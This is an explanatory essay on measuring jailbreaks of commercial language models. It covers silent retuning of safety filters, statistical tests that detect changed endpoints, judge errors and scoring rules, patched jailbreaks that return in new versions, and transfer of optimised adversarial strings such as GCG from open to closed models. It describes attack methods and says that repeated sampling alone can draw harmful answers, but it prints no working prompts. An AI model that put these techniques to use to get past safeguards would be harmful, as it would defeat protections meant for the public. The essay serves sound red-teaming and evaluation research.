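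After protests from researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now openly go to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. This concern has some merit, because an attacker can use the same notice as an honest tester to learn which part of the system stopped a prompt, and so what to work on next. But without such a notice, an outsider checking a jailbreak report can't tell a patch from a weakened answer.

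The filters then changed twice more within two months. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and brought it back around the start of July with a new cybersecurity filter to block the jailbreak technique reported in June, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Fable 5 then scored lower on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In June it had scored 69.7% and 61.3% on two kinds of task, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After its return it scored 54.8% overall, roughly ten points lower than in June, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new filter, which flagged more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Scores on professional services tasks hardly moved, so a tester who checked only those would have missed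 the change.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology filter should block and retrained the filter on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model that answered flagged requests. If the filter flagged the same biology prompt in June and in August, Opus 4.8 would have answered it the first time and Opus 5 the second, instead of Fable 5.

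In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small probe, an unnamed tester notes that Anthropic can retune Fable 5's safety filter without changing the model, so the same questions may give different figures later. The tester sent 120 ordinary exam questions through Claude Code, and the filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The percentages for each subject are rough because each had only 15 questions.

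The probe's results also differ from those of other evaluators. The filter blocked none of the probe's 15 questions on computer security, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The tester suggests that the filter may react more to practical requests than to questions about concepts. In the probe, blocked questions produced an error message, but The Batch says Claude Code passes them to Opus 4.8. The two accounts may involve different versions or modes of the tool.

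Retuning can change what counts as a jailbreak. When Anthropic decides to allow something that its filters had blocked only out of caution, any minor jailbreak for it stops counting as one, even though nothing was patched, because the model will now give the same help to anyone who asks.

### How an outsider can detect a silent change

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial service's weights or filters, but they can compare samples of its output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test.

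1. Choose a set of prompts. Their main set had 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the service, and ten from a reference. The reference can be the published weights running on the tester's own machine, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character. Do this for every such pair.
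4. Calculate the average match between two reference answers, between two answers from the service, and between one of each. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.
5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups and repeat the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the two systems probably differ.

For example, suppose two reference answers match at 30 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 22. The result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. If both sets came from the same system, mixed pairs would also match at about 30 positions, and the result would be close to zero.

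In simulations, Gao and colleagues changed models in known ways, such as storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test caught the typical change 77.4% of the time. They then used a stricter threshold of 1% to check 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights, and one of these differed about as much as if the provider had swapped in another company's model.

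Those services have changed since, and newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token back, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Rounding makes these probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method averages them and looks for an unusually large shift. The researchers queried 189 endpoints (each is one provider's connection to one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

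The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. In the monitoring data, endpoints changed 0.86 times a year on average. At that rate, about one in three would change at least once in the six months after a jailbreak report. But the rates ranged from 2.2 changes a year at the provider Fireworks to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

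Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are tied. At temperature zero, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, because of the rounding effects that He described. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the prompt always produces the same token.

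To find these prompts, the researchers send many very short inputs three times each and keep the ones that give more than one answer. They sample up to five of them 50 times as a baseline, then three times a day to monitor for changes. A single prompt would be unreliable, because one evenly split between two answers gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. With five such prompts, the chance that every one gives three identical answers when nothing has changed is about 0.1%. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints, including Together AI's switch of models.

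### What these comparisons miss

An alarm shows that the output has changed but not why, because new hardware, a new system prompt and further training can all set it off. A tester who gets an alarm between two jailbreak tests knows that the first result may no longer apply, but not whether the developer patched anything.

The comparisons can also miss the changes that matter most for jailbreaks. A filter that reacts only to dangerous requests doesn't affect the response to a harmless prompt such as the letter "x", so a provider could retune its filters every day without being detected. Testers can avoid this problem by using harmful requests as probes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did so when it checked unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, applying Gao and colleagues' test to two standard collections of harmful requests as well as to mathematics and science questions.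 It warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a service runs the official model, because the test covers only the answers collected. For instance, ten answers per prompt would rarely reveal that a jailbreak's success rate had fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

Every method also needs a baseline. Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model like Fable 5, so outsiders can make the comparison only if someone saved samples when the jailbreak was first reported. Few people who find a jailbreak by chance will have thought to save any.

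### When the judges differ

Two testers who reach the same system can still report different success rates if they use different judges. StrongREJECT, a widely used benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to make these measurements more reliable. It includes an AI judge and a set of forbidden requests guided by the combined usage rules of several developers. Beyer and colleagues later gave 5.27 million model outputs to both that judge and the judge from HarmBench, another popular benchmark. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, so changing the judge could reverse a ranking.

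A judge can distort a comparison even when both testers use the same one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

tα + f(1 − α).

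In one example, jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it would recognise 90% of successes and wrongly flag 30% of failures, perhaps because that system's refusals are wordier.

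A patch can have the same effect, because it often changes how a model words its refusals. If a patch stops a jailbreak completely, α is zero and the measured rate equals f, so with the first system's judge the jailbreak would still appear to succeed 16% of the time. Testers who know t and f can solve the formula for α, but they have to estimate both again after the patch. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence, which is enough to expose a badly wrong judge but not one that errs on 1% of outputs.

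Testers may also disagree about whether a request was forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed. A model that answers an allowed request hasn't been jailbroken, even if the judge marks the answer as a jailbreak.

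### Success per attempt and success in ten attempts

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a result even when every response is judged correctly. Suppose a jailbreak works on 40 of 100 harmful requests, with a 90% chance per attempt, and never works on the other 60. After a patch, it can work on all 100, but with only a 15% chance per attempt. With one attempt per request, the patch lowers the expected success rate from 36% to 15%, but if testers make ten attempts per request and count any success, it raises the rate from about 40% to about 80%.

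| Measure | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | 36% | 15% |
| Share of requests with a success in ten attempts | 40% | 80% |

A tester who counts successful attempts will report that the patch cut the success rate by more than half. One who counts requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts will report that the rate doubled. The ten-attempt rate is the better guide when attempts are easy to repeat and a single answer can do serious harm. The per-attempt rate matters more if the provider notices repeated attempts and closes the account. Beyer and colleagues point out that a long run of very similar prompts is easy to spot.

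Published comparisons have mixed the two measures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. For each request, the new attack's result was selected from 392 responses, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, while the rival had only one response. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

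Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the requests came from the doubtful set of 160, so the 83% is weak evidence about current systems. But it is a good reason to ask, whenever someone reports a new jailbreak, how often the plain request would have worked in the same number of attempts.

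### What a reproducible report must record

Most of these problems are easy to avoid at the time of a test and hard to repair later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often don't clearly define their success rate, and that results often can't be reanalyzed unless the testers logged their experiments in great detail. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for evaluations tied to a fixed model version and for testers to decide in advance how many attempts an attacker gets.

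For a jailbreak report, this means recording at least the following:

- the full model name, the provider, whether the tester used an app or the API, and the time of every attempt;
- the exact text of the system prompt and of every message, with the temperature, reasoning setting and length limit, plus the chat template and number format if the tester ran the model;
- any notice, refusal reason or log entry that shows that a filter acted or that another model answered;
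- the number of attempts, including the failures, and the rule for when to stop;
- every response in full, the judge and its instructions, and the judge's error rates on a sample checked by hand;
- the rule that makes the request forbidden, and how often the bare request works without the jailbreak;
- answers to a few harmless prompts from the same day, as a baseline for detecting later changes.

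A casual user who finds a jailbreak will rarely do all of this. The exact text, the model name and the times matter most, because the developer can repeat the attempts and measure how often the jailbreak works, but can't guess what the user typed.

An outsider usually can't record a filter's version, because providers seldom publish it. The developer should be able to look it up if the report gives exact times. In June, Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. If a report arrived within that period, the company could in principle find the original conversation and check which filter was running and which model answered.

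## Whether old jailbreaks return in new model versions

A patch that passes every test on one version of a model may be missing from the next. Companies release new versions every few months, and old jailbreak prompts stay online, so anyone can easily retry them on release day. Some people have a business reason to do so. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for models that companies offer online, cites a count of 212 malicious services on underground markets. Their sellers either used jailbreak prompts on public models or ran models without safeguards.

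### How a fix gets lost

Whether a fix carries over to a new model version depends on where the developer put it. Refusal training puts it in the weights. A new model trained from scratch learns the fix only if the developer uses similar training examples again. If the developer instead continues training the old weights, the new version starts with the fix, but the extra training can weaken it.

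A filter sits outside the model, so a developer can reuse it with a new version, and it will react to the same inputs as before. But a more capable model may understand disguised requests that the old one couldn't, and the filter's developers had no reason to cover those. A system prompt is the easiest fix to copy, but its effectiveness depends on how well the new model follows it.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a fix that attaches a small set of extra trained numbers to an otherwise unchanged model. Jailbreaks worked for all 100 harmful behaviours in the sample before the fix and for none after it, which matched the result for an improved version of the model. Because the fix exists only in the attachment, a developer who released another model without it, and without some other retraining, would probably release the old weakness too.

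Suppose the publisher of detective novels uses a filter to block requests for the murderer's diary, and has trained its model to refuse requests for the murderer's letters. A year later it switches to a newer model. The filter still blocks requests for the diary, but nobody has trained the new model to refuse requests for the letters, so users can again get letters that name the murderer. The new model can also read questions written backwards, which the old one couldn't, so writing a request backwards now works, though it had always failed before.

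Only the letters are a regression, meaning the return of a failure that the publisher had fixed. Nobody had fixed the backwards trick, because the old model wasn't capable enough for it to work. *From Models to Services* cites research that traces jailbreaks partly to cases like this, where a model's skills training covers more than its safety training. A tester who compares only the two versions can't tell the letters from the backwards trick, because in both cases a prompt that failed on the old version works on the new one. To show a regression, the tester needs to see the same prompt work, stop working after a patch, and work again after a later change.

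Most studies report only how many jailbreaks work on each version, not which ones. If 30 of 100 known jailbreaks work on an old version and 20 work on its successor, all 20 may be among the original 30, or 15 of them may have failed on the old version.

### The first comparisons, in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested one jailbreak on the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. They asked each question on its own, then inside the most popular prompt from a large online collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks. The prompt told the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. The table gives the percentage of questions that each snapshot answered directly.

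| Model and question | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100 | 96 |

Over the three months, GPT-4 became much more resistant to the most popular jailbreak in the collection. The jailbreak's success rate fell by far more than chance could explain, though it still worked on almost a third of the questions. GPT-3.5 hardly changed over the same period, and chance could explain the small differences.

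GPT-4's improvement may not have come from a patch. Chen and colleagues also found that the June snapshot had become worse at following simple instructions. When they told it not to apologise or mention being an AI, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. A role-play jailbreak depends on the model following instructions, so part of the drop in jailbreak success may be a side effect of this decline. If so, the jailbreak could return if OpenAI made the model more obedient again, even if nobody removed a fix.

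For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared in 2022 and 2023, and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. They identified five that were highly effective against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest of which had been online for more than 240 days. Its time online doesn't show whether it kept working through every model update or stopped working for a while and then worked again.

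OpenAI has long since replaced all these models. Later researchers have compared many more versions, and their results are just as uneven.

### Three attacks on 33 versions

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested ten versions of OpenAI's GPT models, thirteen of Meta's Llama and ten of Alibaba's Qwen. They used three automated attacks on a published set of forbidden questions:

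- GPTFuzz starts from jailbreak templates that people wrote and changes them at random.
- PAIR has one AI model write a jailbreak, read the target's reply and try to improve the prompt.
- TAP works like PAIR but follows several lines of revision at once, and a third model weeds out unpromising prompts before the target sees them.

GPT-4 acted as the judge. The researchers ran every test three times and averaged the results, with the temperature set to zero for the GPT models. The table gives the percentage of cases each version refused, so a higher number means more resistance. The "plain" column gives the results for the same questions without an attack.

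| Version | Plain | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 (v0613) | 71.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 (v1106) | 100.0 | 56.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 (v0125) | 97.5 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
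| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5 became more resistant to jailbreaks in November 2023 but lost most of that gain two months later. The January version did about as badly against PAIR and TAP as the June version had. It still refused 97.5% of harmful questions asked without a jailbreak, so a developer who tested only those would have missed nearly all of the loss.

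Many users never had the resistant November version, because in February 2024 OpenAI switched the short name gpt-3.5-turbo directly from the June version to the January one. For people who used that name, resistance improved somewhat against GPTFuzz and barely improved against the other attacks. Resistance fell only for those who had chosen the November version by its full name and then switched to the January version.

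GPT-4 got better at resisting jailbreaks until January 2024. The April version refused only 13.7% of GPTFuzz attacks, fewer than the June 2023 version, but its refusal rate against PAIR and TAP fell by just five to seven points. Since GPTFuzz builds on templates that people wrote, the April version may have lost resistance specifically to familiar prompts. But it also answered more questions asked without a jailbreak, so it may simply have been more willing to help.

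Each new version of GPT-4o scored higher than the one before in every column, although the last gain against PAIR is within the variation between runs. The largest drop in the table is from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The April version of GPT-4 refused 63.4% of PAIR attacks, and the first GPT-4o, dated five weeks later, refused 10.6%. Liu and colleagues treat the two as separate families and don't discuss this drop, but it would have affected a company that moved its chat service from one model to the other.

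### Why resistance may have come and gone

OpenAI introduced new systems to enforce its usage policies around the time of the November version of GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues suspect that these systems made that version more resistant to jailbreaks and worse at ordinary work. On a standard test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the November version was right 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. It also often ignored the required answer format. As with GPT-4 in 2023, a model that follows instructions badly may resist some jailbreaks for that reason alone.

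The researchers couldn't look inside OpenAI's models, so they instead trained a small open one, Qwen2 7B, on about 20,000 safety examples. Its refusal rate against PAIR rose from 16.9% to 86.3%, but its accuracy on the same test of positive and negative sentences fell from 83.8% to 52.2%. A developer who sees a loss like that has good reason to make the next version less strict, which could let jailbreaks return. Whether OpenAI did this in January 2024 isn't public.

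The Qwen results also show that a model can get better at refusing plain questions while getting worse at resisting some attacks. Between versions 1.5 and 2.5 of the 72-billion-parameter model, refusals of plain questions rose from 21.9% to 91.9%. Refusals fell from 34.8% to 14.9% against PAIR and from 35.6% to 20.6% against TAP, but rose from 8.8% to 23.8% against GPTFuzz. On the smallest Qwen models, refusals of plain questions rose from 25.0% to 90.6% over four versions, but refusals under the three attacks hardly changed.

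The Llama results are harder to interpret because eight of the thirteen versions are base models, which Meta had not yet trained to act as assistants. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 88.8% against PAIR, while the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, scored 43.1%. Base models tend to continue a text instead of answering it, so the judge probably counted much useless output as refusals. Among the chat versions, the small Llama 3 resisted PAIR and TAP better than the small Llama 2 did, but it resisted GPTFuzz less well. The large Llama 3 did better than the large Llama 2 against PAIR, worse against TAP and about the same against GPTFuzz.

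### What the refusal rates can't settle

The judge may have distorted the GPT results too. Liu and colleagues took the judge's instructions from JailbreakRadar, a benchmark that counts a response as a success if it shows any willingness to help, even without useful content. *JailMeter* (2026) tested those instructions, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, on responses that people had labelled. The judge caught 98.6% of the real successes, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also marked about 91% of the failures as successes.

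The judge can't have done that badly for Liu and colleagues. If it had wrongly flagged 91% of failed jailbreaks as successes, it couldn't have reported refusal rates much above 9%, yet some GPT-4 versions had rates over 70%. The test responses in *JailMeter* were probably harder to judge, and GPT-4 is a stronger judge. The exact rates in the table are still doubtful. The large changes between versions are more believable, unless a new version worded its refusals differently and this misled the judge.

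Liu and colleagues also describe their procedure in two ways. In the introduction, they generate the attacks with other models and then try them on every version, which would be a replay of the same attacks. In the section on jailbreaks, the attacking program uses the target's replies to refine its prompts, which would be a new search on each version. The second description is more likely to be correct for PAIR and TAP, because both work by reading the target's replies.

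If the researchers replayed fixed prompts, the fall in GPT-3.5's resistance means that particular old jailbreaks started working again. If they ran a new search on each version, it means only that the search succeeded more often, perhaps with prompts nobody had used before. That would matter just as much to a developer, but it wouldn't show that a patched prompt worked again.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly in early 2024. To save time, they used only classification tasks, such as sorting sentences into positive and negative. The weekly results therefore include no jailbreaks and can't show whether any stopped working or returned between dated versions.

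### Replaying the same prompts on newer models

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the problem by keeping their prompts fixed. For the data company Appen, 26 experienced testers wrote 726 prompts that tried to get models to help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and the rest combined text with an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each developer. People rated how harmful each response was without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

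| Older and newer model | Text, older | Text, newer | Image, older | Image, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30 | 26 | 9 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 20 | 5 | 19 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63 | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31 | 33 | 47 | 35 |

Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the rate at which the same prompts produced harmful content rose from 19% in the older GPT models to 27% in the newer ones, and from 9% to 19% for Claude. It fell somewhat for the other two families. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright far less often.

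The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of the older models. The table uses the appendix's figures, but the main text gives much lower rates, including 4% instead of 30% for GPT-4o on text prompts. GPT-5 resisted text prompts slightly better than GPT-4o according to the appendix, but much worse according to the main text. Both sets of figures show the overall rise for GPT and Claude.

The raters also changed, from 17 people in the first round to 12 in the second. If the second group had been stricter, success rates should have risen for all four families, so a change in strictness can't explain all of the results. A bigger limitation is that Ford and colleagues wrote new prompts instead of collecting jailbreaks that developers had patched. Their results show that resistance can fall from one generation to the next, but not that a fix disappeared. The developers have since replaced the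 newer models too.

The most recent replay comes from 0DIN, which pays researchers to report jailbreaks and offers a tool that scans models for them. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN runs its whole catalogue of jailbreaks, all of which had worked before, against each new model on release. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

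Eleven is a minimum, because Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June cut the test short. Hall expected the number to rise once access returned. He doesn't say how large the catalogue is, how many times 0DIN tried each jailbreak or how it judged success. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that known jailbreaks keep working, though these figures mostly reflect well on Anthropic.

Fable 5's filters may also explain much of the fall from 91 to 11. They handled flagged requests differently in the app and the API, and Hall doesn't say which 0DIN used. Some of the 80 or more jailbreaks that stopped working may have failed because a filter detected them, and these could work again if Anthropic loosened the filter, as it did for biology in August.

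Success rates would likely have fallen somewhat even without a patch. A jailbreak enters such a catalogue because it worked on an earlier model, often after its author had adjusted it to that model. Hughes and colleagues found that even on the same model, a prompt that has worked once often fails when sent again. A new model that was no safer overall would therefore probably still resist many of the catalogue's prompts. It might be just as vulnerable to prompts written for it, but replaying old ones can't test this.

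*JailMeter* also found that attacks generally worked less often on newer models. It tested 11 attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using a stricter standard that counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete and did what the original question asked. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they failed to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and gave irrelevant answers. A more capable successor could therefore fall for prompts that a weaker model had failed to follow.

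### How much of this is regression

None of these studies tracks a particular jailbreak that worked, was known to be patched, and then worked again. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 come closest, because resistance first rose and then fell. But OpenAI hasn't said that it patched those attacks, and the prompts may have differed between versions. Ford and colleagues found drops in resistance without an earlier fix, while Chen and colleagues and 0DIN found mostly increases. Together, the studies are good evidence that resistance doesn't rise steadily with each release, but they provide very little evidence about how often patched jailbreaks return.

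Measuring whether old jailbreaks return would require a separate record for each jailbreak, with repeated attempts on every version. Suppose a catalogue holds 130 patched jailbreaks, and each still works on 1% of attempts. A tester who tries each one once on a new version has a 73% chance of seeing at least one succeed, even if the new version is as safe as the old one. Before calling this a regression, the tester should send the successful prompt to both versions a few hundred more times and compare the success rates.

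Developers are best placed to keep such a record because they know which jailbreaks they fixed, when, and how. OpenAI's regression tests before the release of GPT-6 Astra are a step toward one. Outsiders who keep a catalogue of jailbreaks could also help. For instance, 0DIN could report whether any of the 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 had failed on Opus 4.8. Any that had failed might be true regressions, and Anthropic could then check whether it had ever patched them.

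## Why the same jailbreak works on different models

A jailbreak found on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a second publisher of detective novels runs its own assistant on another company's model, and the request for the murderer's diary works there too. The first publisher's filter doesn't protect the second, which may not know it has a problem. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of jailbreaks for image generators, found that prompts adapted to one model could succeed more than half the time on another. Fixing one model therefore doesn't automatically protect a developer's other models or a competitor's users.

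Transfer also helps attackers jailbreak closed models. The most efficient programs for finding jailbreaks need access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. An attacker can instead run the search on a model that anyone can download, where no provider sees the failed attempts, and then try the result on a closed one.

### Strings that carried over to closed models

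Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that this could work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. At each step, it uses the model's weights to estimate which single-token replacements would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. It then tests a batch of these replacements and keeps the best one, usually ending up with a string that looks like nonsense.

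The researchers optimised each string on 25 requests and at least two models at once, so that it wouldn't depend on the details of any one request or model. The models, which anyone can download, were versions of Vicuna and, for one string, also Guanaco. The researchers then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent them to closed models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

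| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two strings from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| String from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the four strings worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per prompt, so each request got up to 32 attempts. A single string succeeded much less often. Longer optimisation didn't always help. In one run, success on closed models rose during the first half and then fell, probably because the string had begun to fit peculiarities of the models used to optimise it.

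### Strings that didn't

Developers have since replaced all those closed models, but the dispute over the result is still relevant. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) made strings with the same program and source models, then tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much each string raised the share of 25 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, compared with the same requests without the string.

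Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had gone through preference optimisation for safety, which trains a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. The average increase was close to zero on all six. The strings worked better on some, but not all, of the other models, whose developers had relied on training them to imitate example answers.

Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model also failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and strings made on the larger model failed on the smaller one. But many of these strings barely worked on the model they were made on. Strings made on the larger model raised the success rate on that same model by an average of only four percentage points, so there was little effect to transfer.

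When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings, they got similar success rates on three open models (Vicuna, MPT and one Guanaco model). The strings also transferred to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. They failed completely on the smaller Llama 2, for which Zou and colleagues had published no transfer rate. The two studies agree on the models they both tested, and they reach different conclusions mainly because they tested different sets of models.

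The two groups also count successes differently. Zou and colleagues' highest figures use the best of several strings, while Meade and colleagues' main figures average the results of three. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find widely transferable strings, not that none exist.

Preference optimisation can't fully explain which models resist. OpenAI used it on GPT-3.5, which was the easiest closed model to break. Meade and colleagues used it to train a small model, which was about as vulnerable as a version trained on example answers. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, making it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) found the same pattern with an improved search program. A string made on Vicuna succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rate stayed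 low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings made on another source model, the small Qwen3-4B, and found that they also worked best on related models.

| String made for | Qwen3-4B (source) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 61.3% | 24.7% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Many tasks | 47.5% | 36.0% | 29.6% | 7.7% |

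The strings made for one task worked better on the source model but worse on every other model. *SALSA* (2026) also warns that strings optimised for individual requests can overfit and transfer poorly.

### Measuring how alike two models are

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests whether similarity between models explains why jailbreaks transfer. Each layer of a model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations. Prompts that the model treats as alike get similar numbers. Two models' numbers aren't directly comparable, so the paper compares which prompts get similar numbers within each model.

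1. They gave 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models the same 10,000 harmless prompts, and recorded each prompt's representation about 80% of the way through the layers.
2. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in that model.
3. For each pair of models, they divided the number of neighbour links that both models had by the number that at least one had.

If, for every prompt, two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours, they have 150 different neighbours between them, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using only harmless prompts keeps the models' refusals from directly affecting the measure.

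The researchers then applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from every model. StrongREJECT's judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the first model, and counted it as a success on the second if its highest score there reached 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times on both models therefore succeeds on the second, even though its strength on the first is only 0.09.

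A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more alike. The prediction was never poor for highly similar pairs, and it was also good for some dissimilar ones. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. It doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, because models from one family also share training data and methods.

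To test the cause, Angell and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. They also trained the student on some of its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 to 59 in 100.

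After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher. The teacher and the collection of jailbreaks hadn't changed, so the student had become a better guide to which jailbreaks would work on the teacher. New GCG strings made on the trained student also worked better on the teacher than strings made on the original student.

This is fairly good evidence that making models more alike increases transfer, and it fits Zou and colleagues' suspicion about Vicuna. But it comes from only three pairs and one kind of newly made attack, and the training may have changed more than the similarity measure captures. A model trained on another model's answers also doesn't necessarily gain that model's defences. Meade and colleagues trained a model on Llama 2's answers, and it learned to refuse plain harmful requests but remained easy to jailbreak with adversarial strings.

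### Ordinary language and optimised strings

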